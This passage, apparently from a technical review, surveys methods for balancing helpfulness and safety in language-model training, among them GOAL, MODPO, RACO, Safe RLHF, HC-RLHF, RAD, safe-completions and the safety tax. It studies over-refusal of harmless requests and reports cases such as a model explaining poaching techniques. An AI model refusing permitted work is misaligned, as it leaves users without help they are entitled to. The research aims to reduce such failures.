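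The researchers made 5,856 such examples and used them in place of the ordinary safety data. The resulting Llama 3 model had a harmless rate of 96.5% and a helpfulness win rate of 79.1%. The best competing methods reached about 94–95% and 69–70%, while standard DPO on the mixed data reached 56.2% and 71.1%.

The new prompts also made safety training more durable. When the researchers trained a model for safety and then for helpfulness with standard DPO, its harmless rate fell from 90.4% to 56.5% in the second stage. With MORA's data, the harmless rate ended at 99.3%. The win rates were similar, at 72.3% and 73.2%, so the benefit here was almost entirely in safety.

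It is unclear how much of this comes from rewriting the prompts, because the standard DPO model learned from existing responses, whereas MORA sampled new ones and selected among them. In the earlier experiment, new samples for the original prompts had already produced a harmless rate above 99%. A fair test would use the same sampling, selection and helpfulness data for both methods.

Even if the rewriting works, it avoids the conflict in the original request. The user still gets no help with the car, and the helpfulness score rises because the rewritten message adds a question the model can answer. MORA may remove the side effect by teaching the model to refuse only the harmful part. The tests could not show whether MORA helps with borderline requests, because they used ordinary instructions for helpfulness and openly harmful ones for safety.

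### Harmful examples that affect harmless ones

A shortcut can lead a model to apply what it learned about harmful requests to harmless ones. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes another way this could happen, even when every training example has the correct answer.

For each training example, a program calculates a loss, which is high when the model gives the correct answer a low probability. It then calculates the gradient, which lists, for each parameter, how the loss would change if that parameter increased slightly. Training moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Because the model uses the same parameters for every example, a step that improves one answer also changes the probabilities of others.

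Take a harmless question that sounds dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. Let m be the log-probability of a refusal minus the log-probability of a helpful answer, so that a higher m means a stronger tendency to refuse. Let h be the average gradient from harmful examples with refusals as their correct answers. After one training step on those examples,

change in m ≈ η · (g_refuse · h − g_help · h)

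Here η is the size of the step, and g_refuse and g_help are the gradients for refusing and answering the harmless Python question. The dot products g · h are large when the two gradients point in similar directions. If learning to refuse harmful requests resembles learning to refuse the Python question more than learning to answer it, the step makes the model more likely to refuse the Python question.

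Suppose η is 0.01 and the two dot products are 5 and 2. One step raises m by 0.03, which increases the odds of a refusal over a helpful answer by about 3%. A hundred such steps would multiply the odds by about 20 if nothing offset them. This first-order argument treats the change in m as proportional to the step size, so it is accurate only for very small steps.

Harmful examples can add up in this way because their gradients are so similar. In Llama 2 7B, ten directions accounted for 78% of the squared size of these gradients. Some of the similarity comes from the shared wording of refusals, and the harmful prompts add to it. When Chen and colleagues paired harmless prompts with the same refusals, ten directions accounted for 57%. With helpful answers to the harmless prompts, the figure was 29%.

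The researchers then tested the argument on 200 risky-sounding but harmless prompts not used in training. They split the predicted change in m into the part from the ten main directions and the part from everything else. If the first part is positive and larger than the second, a small enough step must make refusal more likely. This held for 70–84% of the prompts, depending on the model and the stage of training.

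The effect may still be small. In the typical case, the part from the main directions was only about 1.2 times as large as the remainder, so the remainder could cancel most of it. The predicted changes also had correlations of only 0.24 to 0.37 with the actual changes after a step of realistic size. First-order predictions become exact as steps shrink, so correlations this low suggest that the argument leaves much of what happens in real training unexplained.

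Chen and colleagues based their training method, GOAL, on this explanation. When the model learns from a harmless prompt that sounds risky, GOAL removes the part of the gradient that lies in the ten main refusal directions. GOAL also trains the model to represent harmful and harmless prompts more differently, because plots of Llama 2's representations showed the two groups separated in a middle layer but overlapping in later ones. Such plots show only a few of each layer's dimensions, so the groups may be more distinct than they look.

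The training set had 200 harmful prompts, 200 ordinary ones and 100 that were harmless but sounded risky. The table shows the results for Llama 2 7B. None of the training examples came from the CoCoNot benchmark. The safety score is the share of safe responses across four sets of harmful prompts.

| Training | OR-Bench Hard-1K answered | CoCoNot answered | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original chat model) | 26.5% | 72.0% | 99.8% |
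| Ordinary fine-tuning on the 500 examples | 66.0% | 88.1% | 97.9% |
| Fine-tuning with gradient removal only | 72.0% | 88.9% | 98.1% |
| Full GOAL method | 77.0% | 90.2% | 98.6% |

GOAL did best, but ordinary fine-tuning on correctly labelled examples produced most of the improvement. The gradient measurements show the same pattern across three models. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the average value of m by 0.24 to 0.31, and removing part of the gradient lowered it by a further 0.03 to 0.06.

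GOAL's success is also only indirect evidence for the explanation, because the method leaves the gradients from harmful examples unchanged. The researchers tested the explanation more directly by halving the weight of those examples. The share of Hard-1K prompts answered rose only from 66.0% to 68.6%, and the share of safe XSTest prompts answered did not change, while the safety score fell from 97.9% to 87.8%. If harmful examples were the main cause of over-refusal, halving their weight should have reduced it more. Chen and colleagues say they have not shown that these examples are the sole cause.

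### Shared parts of the language model

Both the reward-model study and the gradient account assume that helpfulness and safety depend on the same parts of a network. Li and Kim (2026), in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, examined this in chat models by removing groups of neurons and channels (the connections that carry their outputs) and measuring the effects. In Llama 2 7B, removing the 1.3% of units most specific to safety raised the success rate of harmful requests from 10% to 66%, while average accuracy on general tasks fell by only 1.3 points. About 13% of the units were specific to general ability, 15% seemed redundant, and about 70% apparently contributed to both safety and general ability.

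When Li and Kim trained the model further on Dolly, a set of ordinary instructions, some of the shared units became specific to general ability, and more than half of the safety units became shared. The share of unsafe responses to one set of harmful prompts rose from 2.4% to 25.0%. When they froze the safety units and all the shared units during training, it rose only to 13.9%. Training on harmless data therefore made the model less safe, partly by changing units that safety depended on.

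The 70% figure needs some caution because the shared group is what remained after the researchers picked out the other three. They also measured general ability, using tests such as multiple-choice questions, rather than willingness to help. The freezing experiment is stronger evidence, but freezing prevented only about half of the damage. Changes to the same units can also cause harm in the other direction, which may be one reason safety training sometimes reduces reasoning ability.

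### Conflicts that remain after training

Better data and training can reduce much of this harm. Including a hundred correctly labelled harmless prompts in a small training set more than doubled the share of Hard-1K prompts that Llama 2 answered. Reward models trained on both goals learned a distinction that those trained on only one missed, and combined prompts may teach a model to refuse only part of a message. In all these cases, the prompt contains enough information to identify a good response, but the model has failed to use it.

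With openly harmful requests, however, no response can both fully satisfy the user and be safe. Developers want the model to refuse these requests, so the choice is not difficult for them, even though refusing lowers a helpfulness score that ignores safety.

Dual-use requests do create a difficult choice. Suppose two people send OpenAI's firework question in the same words, one for a harmless purpose and the other for a harmful one. If the model has no other information about them, it must refuse both at the same rate. If it refuses 30% of the time, it refuses 30% of the harmless users and helps 70% of the harmful ones. If it can only answer fully or refuse, its over-refusal rate and harmful compliance rate on that question add up to 100%, whatever the training method.

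Information about the user or the earlier conversation may reduce this conflict by showing that the two requests differ. The model can also give a partial answer, as in OpenAI's safe-completions, explaining the general principle but leaving out details that would mainly help someone cause harm. That may be enough for a student, but a professional who runs firework displays might need more.

Someone then has to decide how much risk to accept. If 999 of every 1,000 people who ask the question have a harmless purpose, a full answer helps all of them, but it also helps the one person with a harmful purpose. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much the answer is worth to the 999 and how much damage the other person could do with it.

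## Retraining with both goals in the objective

When a developer retrains a model, the training objective includes a decision about how much risk to accept. The objective can add a helpfulness score to a safety score, multiply the two, or cap the expected harm. This choice determines how much an answer's helpfulness can offset its harm.

### Adding the scores

The simplest change to standard RLHF replaces its single reward with a weighted sum:

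maximise over π:  E[w · r_help(x, y) + (1 − w) · r_safe(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The weight w lies between 0 and 1, and r_safe can be the cost score with its sign reversed. The table applies this objective to the earlier example about cleaning products, with β = 1 as before. Answer A refuses, B names the products that must not be mixed, and C adds quantities and a procedure.

| Weight on helpfulness | A | B | C | Average helpfulness | Expected cost |
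|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.78 | 1.74 | 1.57 |
| 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.66 | 1.58 | 1.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 1.25 | 0.84 |
| 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.93 | 0.42 |

Lowering the weight makes C rarer but refusals more common. At w = 0.2 the model refuses 28% of the time, compared with 20% for the reference model. B scores only 0.2 points more than A, the refusal, so part of the probability that C loses goes to A.

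The effect of a given weight also depends on the scales of the two scores. If the cost model's scores were twice as large, a weight of 0.5 would give C a probability of 0.21 instead of 0.42. Developers therefore have to find a good weight by trial and error, and each trial requires a training run.

DPO can make each run simpler because it needs no reinforcement learning. One version trains on helpfulness pairs and safety pairs together and weights the two losses. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, call this DPO loss weighting and propose an alternative, MODPO, which has the same optimum as the weighted-sum objective above. The derivation starts from the exact solution of that objective, rearranged as

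w · r_help + (1 − w) · r_safe = β · log(π/π_ref) + β · log Z

Solving for r_help and putting the result into the Bradley–Terry model makes Z cancel, as in ordinary DPO. The loss for a pair in which y⁺ is the more helpful response is

−log σ( (β/w) · D − ((1 − w)/w) · [r_safe(y⁺) − r_safe(y⁻)] )

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), and D is log(π/π_ref) for y⁺ minus the same quantity for y⁻. With w = 1 this is ordinary DPO. With a smaller w, the second term changes how strongly the model should favour the more helpful response, depending on how safe each response is.

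In the example, C scores one point higher than B on helpfulness and two points higher on cost. With β = 1, ordinary DPO on helpfulness would train toward D = 1, which multiplies the odds of C over B by 2.7. In MODPO with the same β and w = 0.5, the expression inside σ is 2D + 2, and it should equal C's helpfulness advantage of 1, so D = −0.5. The odds of C over B fall from 1.67 in the reference model to 1.01, as in the third row of the table.

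Weighting the DPO losses gives a different answer. If judges choose by these scores, they prefer C for helpfulness 73% of the time and for safety 12% of the time. Training on equal amounts of both kinds of judgment teaches the model to prefer C at the average rate, 42.5%, which corresponds to D = −0.30. MODPO averages the underlying scores instead of these percentages, so the strength of each preference has more effect.

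MODPO needs a separate safety reward model, but developers train it once and reuse it for every weighting. On 10,000 examples from BeaverTails, Zhou and colleagues found that MODPO traded off helpfulness and harmlessness at least as well as reinforcement learning on the weighted sum. Across their experiments, MODPO used about a third as much computation as reinforcement learning.

Models retrained for both goals can still give harmful or unhelpful answers, and *MidPO* (Qi, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of each. When a user asked how to capture wild animals for illegal trade, a MODPO model explained how poachers do it. A model trained with Safe RLHF, which caps harm, declined that request but also failed to help a user who asked how to make his wife "explode with laughter". Qi and colleagues blame the first failure on MODPO's fixed weighting and the second on over-optimisation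 of an imperfect reward model. Two selected examples cannot establish either cause, and a different weight might have changed the MODPO model's answer.

### When the gradients conflict

Weighting the losses also weights their gradients, and a step based on the combined gradient can lower one loss while raising the other. Suppose a model has two parameters, with a helpfulness gradient of (3, 1) and a safety gradient of (−1, 1). With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the combined gradient is (2.2, 1.0). A small step against it lowers the helpfulness loss, because its dot product with the helpfulness gradient is 7.6, but raises the safety loss, because its dot product with the safety gradient is −1.2.

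Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, try to avoid such steps with a method called RACO. At each step it does the following:

1. Calculate a DPO gradient for each goal and their weighted sum.
2. Search for a correction that does the most for whichever goal the step would otherwise improve least. The correction's length is a fraction c of the weighted gradient's length.
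3. The correction is itself a mixture of the two gradients. Limit each gradient's share of it to that goal's weight, then restore the correction to its set length.
4. Add the correction to the weighted gradient and update the model.

In the two-parameter example with c = 0.4, the corrected gradient is about (1.5, 1.7). Its dot products with the helpfulness and safety gradients are 6.2 and 0.17. Helpfulness improves less than it did without the correction, but both losses now fall. Without the limit in step 3, the less important goal could dominate the correction. Chen and colleagues saw this happen when they trained a model to write summaries with weights of 0.8 for quality and 0.2 for brevity.

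The RACO paper also proves that wherever RACO converges, the gradient of the ordinary weighted loss is zero. RACO therefore seeks the same kind of compromise as loss weighting. Any advantage has to come from following a better path when training is limited, or from converging to a better point when the loss has several points with zero gradient.

The evidence on safety is encouraging but uneven. The team trained four models from the Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families on BeaverTails preferences and compared RACO with loss weighting and with AMoPO, which adjusts the weights during training. GPT-5.1 judged the responses, prioritizing harmlessness. With a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness, RACO won 53–77% of the time against each method. With a weight of 0.2, it won only 43–48% of the time in three of the comparisons. At that setting, its responses were slightly less harmless but much more helpful, and a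 judge that prioritizes harmlessness would tend to mark them down. The percentages are all consistent with a test set of 166 prompts or fewer, so results within about eight points of 50% could be chance.

### Capping the expected harm

A developer may find it easier to say how much harm is acceptable than how many points of helpfulness a point of harm is worth. Safe RLHF, the method of Dai and colleagues, lets the developer set a limit τ on the average cost:

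maximise over π:  E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)  subject to  E[c(x, y)] ≤ τ

Dai and colleagues first wrote a stricter rule that required every response to every prompt to have a cost of zero or less. They replaced it with a limit on the average cost because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee anything about every possible response.

One way to solve the constrained problem is to subtract a penalty for harm from the reward. Each response scores r − λ · c, where r is its reward, c is its measured harm, and λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, sets the weight on harm. The right λ is the one at which the policy just meets the limit on harm. If the policy would meet the limit without the penalty, λ is zero.

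Suppose a developer sets τ = 0.5 in the cleaning example. Only C has a cost, which is 2, so the model can give C at most 25% of the time. The price that achieves this is about 1.2. At that price C scores 2 − 1.2 × 2 = −0.4, while B still scores 1 and A scores 0. With these scores, the formula for the optimal policy gives

| | A | B | C | Average helpfulness | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
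| No limit | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.78 | 1.74 | 1.57 |
| Average cost at most 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 1.10 | 0.50 |
| No costly answers at all | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 |

The limit lowers average helpfulness from 1.74 to 1.10. C is now worth less than a refusal, yet it still makes up a quarter of the answers because it was so common in the reference model. The Lagrange multiplier also shows that raising τ by 0.01 would improve the objective, helpfulness minus the KL penalty, by about 0.012.

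Nobody knows the right price in advance, so Safe RLHF adjusts it during training. After each update to the model, it changes λ by the rule

log λ_new = log λ + α · λ · (average cost − τ)

The average cost is a running estimate from recent responses, and α sets how fast λ adjusts. In the example, a λ of 1 would lead to an average cost of 0.66, which is above the limit, so λ would rise. A λ of 1.5 would lead to an average cost of 0.31, so λ would fall. The rule updates the logarithm of λ, so λ stays positive.

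Once λ has settled, the objective is a weighted sum. In the cleaning example, setting both w and β to 0.46 in the weighted-sum objective produces the policy in the middle row. The two methods differ when conditions change, because Safe RLHF adjusts λ. If the reference model gave C 80% of the time and A and B 10% each, a fixed λ of 1.2 would let the average cost rise to 1.19, whereas Safe RLHF would raise λ to about 1.9 and keep the cost at 0.5.

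To test whether this adjustment helps, Dai and colleagues trained models with seven fixed harm penalties from 0.01 to 100. Penalties of 0.5 or less favoured helpfulness too much, and those of 5 or more favoured harmlessness too much. Penalties of 1 and 2 gave better compromises, but GPT-4 still judged the Safe RLHF model better. Since a fixed penalty could in theory reach the same optimum, either the course of training must explain the advantage or the seven trials must have missed a good penalty.

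They then ran the procedure three times on Alpaca 7B, an early open chat model. Harmful responses on their test prompts fell from 53.1% to 2.5%. Human judges' ratings imply that the final model would win about 89% of comparisons with the original on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness. These gains show that the full procedure works, but they do not isolate the effect of the limit, because each round also added new human judgments and the later rounds added prompts from red-teaming.

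SafeDPO avoids reinforcement learning. Chittepu and colleagues describe it as a version of the constrained problem that developers can solve by supervised learning. Qi and colleagues group it with MODPO, with a safe/unsafe label replacing the safety reward model's score. The label is easier to obtain than the score, but it doesn't distinguish minor violations from severe ones.

### What an average can hide

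A limit on average cost does little to restrict the worst responses. If all other answers have a cost of zero, a model that gives an answer with a cost of 2 one time in four has the same average, 0.5, as a model that gives an answer with a cost of 50 one time in a hundred. A developer would probably regard the second model as far more dangerous.

Real cost models make this worse because harmless responses score below zero. Nine responses with a cost of −2 and one with a cost of 18 average to zero. If the cost model gives refusals especially low scores, a model could meet the limit by refusing more harmless requests without improving its worst answers.

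The average itself is also uncertain, because developers estimate it from a limited number of responses. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address this problem with HC-RLHF:

1. Set some prompts aside for a final safety test.
2. Train the model on the rest under a deliberately pessimistic limit. The estimated average cost plus a margin must stay below τ, and the margin grows when costs vary more.
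3. Use the model's responses to the reserved prompts to calculate an upper confidence bound on its true average cost.
4. Release the model only if this bound is no higher than τ. Otherwise report that no solution was found, in which case the developer can keep the old model.

Suppose the limit is 0 and the trained model has an average cost of −0.2 on the test prompts, with a standard deviation of 5. At 90% confidence, the upper bound is about −0.10 with 4,000 test prompts, so the model passes. With 400 prompts the bound is 0.12, and the same model fails because the evidence is too weak.

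The team proved that the chance of releasing a model whose true average cost exceeds the limit is no greater than a level the developer chooses. In 30 trials with that level set to 10%, no released model exceeded the cost limit. If the trials were independent, this result is just enough to rule out a failure rate above 10% with 95% confidence. In another experiment, the team trained one Llama 3.2 3B model with Safe RLHF and one with HC-RLHF at each of five limits. The Safe RLHF models exceeded the two strictest limits, while the HC-RLHF models met all five.

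GPT-4 also judged HC-RLHF's responses more helpful than Safe RLHF's on 55 of 100 test prompts and less helpful on 30. A stricter limit cannot raise the best achievable value of the objective, so this gain probably comes partly from differences between the training runs.

The guarantee covers only the average cost, so a model with rare severe failures can still pass. It holds only if users send the same kinds of prompts as in the test, which attackers will not do, and if the cost model is right about what counts as harm. HC-RLHF trains the cost model on rankings alone, without the safe/unsafe labels that set the zero point of Dai and colleagues' cost scale, so an average cost below zero need not mean that typical responses are safe.

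Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, address rare severe harm more directly by comparing whole distributions of cost. One policy's costs are stochastically smaller than another's if, at every cost level, the first policy is no more likely to exceed that level. In the cleaning example, the policy that gives C a quarter of the time passes this test against the reference model, which gives C half the time. A policy whose answers have a cost of 50 one time in a hundred fails, because the reference model's costs never exceed 2.

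Their method, RAD, does not quite enforce this rule. It sorts each policy's costs from lowest to highest, compares them position by position, and adds up the amounts by which the new policy is better, ignoring positions where it is worse. By this measure, the policy with rare catastrophic answers improves on the reference model by 0.98, and the policy that gives C a quarter of the time by only 0.50. RAD's guarantee therefore holds only if no part of the distribution gets worse. Chittepu and colleagues recognise this condition and report that training typically comes close to meeting it.

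Developers can also make RAD give some positions more weight than others. Equal weights correspond to the average cost over all responses. Putting all the weight on the worst 5% corresponds to the average cost of those responses, which is called conditional value at risk in finance.

The team trained seven RAD versions of Qwen 2.5 3B with different weights on the responses, and trained each version three times. The cost model rated 93% of Safe RLHF's responses safe. The four best RAD versions, which all gave more weight to the worst responses, scored 96–97%. The version with equal weights scored 92%, and one that concentrated its weight on a single position scored 88%. On HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts, GPT-4o-mini rated one of the best versions above Safe RLHF in 28% of cases and below it in 20%, with the rest tied. The equal-weight version was about level with Safe RLHF, winning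 38% of cases to Safe RLHF's 40%.

Focusing on the worst responses seems to improve safety modestly, sometimes by making responses less helpful. The version based on conditional value at risk had the highest share of safe responses, but its responses scored lower on helpfulness than Safe RLHF's under the reward model. Neither test shows how often the models produced a severely harmful answer, the failure RAD is meant to prevent.

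### Multiplying the scores

A limit on the average lets harmless responses offset harmful ones, and a weighted sum lets helpfulness offset harm within a single response. OpenAI closed off much of this trade in safe-completions, its training method for GPT-5. Two reward models score each response for helpfulness and safety on a scale from 0 to 1, and the training reward is the product:

reward = helpfulness × safety

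The table compares the product with a weighted sum for some invented scores.

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Weighted sum (0.8 and 0.2) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed, seriously unsafe | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.20 |
| Partial, safe | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Detailed, completely unsafe | 1.0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 0 |

The weighted sum ranks both unsafe answers above the safe partial one, while the product ranks the partial answer first. Lowering the weight on helpfulness would also fix the ranking, since the partial answer beats the first unsafe answer whenever the weight is below two thirds. But a low weight also increases the reward for refusing. At a weight of 0.3, a bare refusal would score 0.70, not far below the partial answer's 0.88. The product gives no reward to a response that is entirely unhelpful or entirely unsafe.

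The model can still sometimes earn a higher reward by trading safety for helpfulness. A response with a helpfulness score of 1.0 and a safety score of 0.7 earns 0.70, more than the safe partial answer. OpenAI's safety model gives such intermediate scores to borderline or minor violations, so how strictly it grades determines how much risk the trained model takes. The developer no longer chooses a weight, but deciding how strictly to grade requires much the same judgment.

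The last two rows of the table show a problem with openly harmful requests. If a bare refusal gets no reward, training doesn't favor it over a dangerous answer. OpenAI addresses this by counting two kinds of helpfulness. Direct helpfulness is how well the response does what the user asked. Indirect helpfulness is how well it serves the user's wellbeing and underlying goals, for example by explaining a refusal clearly or suggesting a safe alternative. A response that does well on either kind gets a high helpfulness score, so a good refusal to a dangerous request gets a higher reward than compliance.

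### How OpenAI trains for safe-completions

OpenAI wanted to move away from training models to either comply or refuse based on whether a request seems acceptable. Its earlier model o3 gave full technical details when a user asked, in neutral language, how to ignite a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. It refused a request for the same details in slightly more suspicious wording. The model based its decision on the user's apparent intent, even though the danger came from the details themselves.

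Training has two stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, OpenAI adds the relevant safety policy to each prompt and has a reasoning model consult it before answering. Another model removes examples with unsafe answers. OpenAI then trains the new model on the original prompts, without the policy text, together with the reasoning and answers, so that it learns to recall and apply the policy by itself. The examples teach it to choose among three modes of response:

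- **Direct answer:** answer harmless requests in full.
- **Safe-completion:** give general guidance without operational details when the policy restricts the content but does not ban it.
- **Refusal with redirection:** decline when even a partial answer would be unsafe, give a brief reason and offer alternatives.

In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model generates responses to safety-related prompts and learns from the product reward. OpenAI also changed its policy on illegal activity to depend on whether a response would materially lower the barrier to harm. For example, the model may describe common methods of car theft in broad terms but may not give instructions. Intent still matters when a user openly says that they want to hurt someone, and the model should then refuse even information that the policy would otherwise allow.

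*AlphaAlign*, by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), bases the reward on the prompt instead. Each training prompt is labelled harmful or harmless. The model earns a reward for refusing harmful prompts, loses points for refusing harmless ones, and earns more when its answers to harmless prompts are above average. A program recognises refusals by matching stock phrases. The method is simple and needs fewer than 200 training steps, but a careful partial answer to a prompt labelled harmful earns no more for its content than full compliance. The product is a more suitable reward for dual-use requests, where a partial answer is often best.

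### The evidence for safe-completions

OpenAI compared safe-completions with refusal training in two ways. A controlled experiment used two models similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. A second comparison was between o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which also differed in many other respects. Both comparisons used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with four responses per prompt. A reasoning model classified each prompt as benign, dual-use or malicious and graded the responses.

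In the controlled experiment, safe-completions made responses to dual-use prompts safer and left safety about the same on benign and malicious prompts. On a scale from 1 to 4, safe responses were slightly more helpful on benign and dual-use prompts and more helpful by over one point on malicious ones. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones, and its safe responses were also more helpful.

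Unsafe responses also became less severe, which average costs don't show. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe responses could have led to moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

The helpfulness results have an important limit because OpenAI scored helpfulness only for safe responses. Suppose a refusal-trained model gives full but unsafe answers to five dual-use prompts and bare refusals to five others. Only the refusals count, so its helpfulness score is 1 out of 4. A model that gives safe partial answers to all ten might score 3. This would look like a large gain, even though five users would get less help than before, and some of them may have had good reasons for asking. The scale also gives a refusal with safety advice a 2 and one with useful alternatives a 3. Much of the gain on malicious prompts may therefore come from better refusals,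 which the training rewarded.

Human judgments partly ease this concern. Reviewers compared pairs of responses to 2,000 prompts about illegal activity and chose the more helpful one, apparently whether or not both were safe. In the controlled experiment, they preferred the safe-completion model 53% of the time and the refusal-trained model 30%. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. The gain in helpfulness is therefore probably real on average, although some users with legitimate requests may still get less help.

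These experiments do not show that multiplying the scores is better than adding them or capping harm. The new method changed the response modes in the examples as well as the reward, and OpenAI compared it only with refusal training. A fair test would keep the examples and reward models the same and change only the formula.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that every GPT-5 model uses safe-completions. The faster model, gpt-5-main, was safer than GPT-4o on requests for illicit advice, an improvement OpenAI credits to the new training, but significantly worse on threatening hate speech and sexual exploitation. OpenAI's reviewers judged the sexual exploitation violations to be minor. These results concern the models of August 2025 and do not establish whether OpenAI trains its later models in the same way.

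## What retraining costs

Retraining with any of these objectives fixes a single balance between helpfulness and safety in the model. If a hospital later needs franker answers about drug doses than a homework app does, the developer has to train again. A system prompt can make a model more cautious without retraining, but it may also make the model refuse more harmless requests, as Röttger and colleagues found with Mistral's 7B model.

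Sometimes the training data has to change as well. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, used the unweighted average of a safety score and a helpfulness score to choose the pairs of responses for training some models, so a 70/30 weighting would have required new pairs and a new run. Each configuration took about 20 GPU-hours (hours on one graphics processor) for models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, used 1,024 processors to make the 671-billion-parameter model DeepSeek-R1 safer, which few organisations could repeat for every group of users.

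### The safety tax

Safety training can also lower a model's scores in mathematics, science or programming. Researchers call this loss the safety tax, and they have studied it mostly in reasoning models, which write many intermediate steps before they answer.

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, measured this cost in three reasoning models that other teams had built from the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. They trained each model on 1,000 harmful questions with safe answers, taken from one of two datasets. In DirectRefusal, every question comes with the same short piece of reasoning and a flat refusal. In SafeChain, a larger DeepSeek model wrote a long chain of reasoning for each question. The table shows accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, followed by the share of harmful answers to 1,000 BeaverTails questions.

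| Stage | s1.1 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill | LIMO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen model | 40.4% / 16.7% | 40.4% / 16.7% | 40.4% / 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 58.6% / 60.4% | 55.6% / 50.7% | 49.5% / 29.5% |
| Then DirectRefusal | 35.4% / 0.8% | 40.4% / 6.3% | 34.8% / 1.2% |
| Then SafeChain | 51.5% / 30.8% | 54.5% / 42.1% | 41.4% / 30.5% |

Reasoning training had made all three models more harmful. Retraining with DirectRefusal reversed that but also erased all their gains on GPQA. For s1.1, average accuracy across GPQA and two mathematics tests fell from 63.4% to 32.5% with DirectRefusal and to 56.3% with SafeChain. SafeChain generally lowered accuracy less than DirectRefusal did, but it also reduced harmfulness less. LIMO lost eight points on GPQA with SafeChain and became no safer.

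Huang, Hu and colleagues conclude that the trade-off seems unavoidable when developers train for reasoning first and safety second. But their experiment is close to a worst case. The safety data contained no ordinary problems, the models went through it five times, and training could change every parameter. DirectRefusal may also have taught the models to think only briefly about everything. The results show that crude safety training can greatly weaken reasoning, but not how much of that loss better training can avoid.

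### Examples in the model's own words

After retraining on SafeChain, the DeepSeek model correctly answered only two fewer of GPQA's 198 questions. A related DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain examples, and the team guessed that safety examples do less damage when they resemble text the model would write itself.

*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method called DGR based on this idea. Before training, the model rewrites every safety example's reasoning and answer in its own words. If a rewrite is too long or includes commentary on the task, a filter restores the original.

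The main tests of DGR used the 7B version of s1.1, which averaged 57.8% on four reasoning benchmarks. Training on DirectRefusal cut this average to 18.5%, while training on the rewritten version cut it to 48.7%. The share of safe responses to harmful prompts rose from 38.3% to 99.5% with the original examples and to 96.3% with the rewritten ones. DGR therefore avoided about three quarters of the drop in reasoning scores while giving up little safety. With STAR-1, a dataset whose reasoning follows written safety policies, it avoided only a fifth of the drop.

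In a further experiment, the team kept the number of examples at 600 and raised the rewritten share from zero to 100%, which increased accuracy from 29.0% to 66.4%. This supports the explanation, but rewriting DirectRefusal also replaces one fixed piece of reasoning with hundreds of different ones, so variety may matter as much as familiarity. Having an unrelated model do the rewriting would separate the two effects. *ThinkSafe* (2026) avoids outside text by steering the model towards refusal and training it on the safety reasoning it then produces.

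The tax disappeared in one variant of DGR, which used QLoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters on top of a compressed copy of the model. Accuracy ended at 59.2%, slightly above the starting point, and 98.7% of responses were safe. But when the team trained on the original examples with QLoRA, the scores on all three sets of harmful prompts were exactly the same as before training. That run seems to have taught the model nothing about safety, so it does not establish whether the rewriting or QLoRA removed the tax.

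### Limiting what training can change

QLoRA is a version of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and adds the product of two thin, trainable matrices to each weight matrix. At the lowest setting, rank 1, a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns gets 8,192 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) treats the safety tax as catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites old skills, and proposes LoRA as a way to keep safety separate from those skills. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports that rank-1 LoRA was enough to make reasoning models about as safe as full training did, while keeping their reasoning close to its original level.

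In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that LoRA did much worse. They gave Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary chat model, supervised safety training followed by DPO. Its score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, fell from 67.3% to 43.3% with full training and to 16.8% with LoRA. Training only a small number of parameters evidently does not guarantee a small change in behaviour.

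Their own method, OGPSA, restricts the direction of each training step. Every few steps it calculates gradients on small samples of ordinary data, for example 200 examples each for helpfulness and truthfulness. It then removes the part of the safety gradient that lies along these reference gradients. With a single reference gradient, the formula is

g_new = g_safe − (g_safe · g_ref / |g_ref|²) · g_ref

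In the earlier example with two parameters, the helpfulness gradient is (3, 1) and the safety gradient is (−1, 1). The new gradient is (−0.4, 1.2). Its dot product with the helpfulness gradient is zero, so a very small step leaves helpfulness unchanged. Its dot product with the safety gradient is 1.6 instead of 2, so safety improves a little more slowly.

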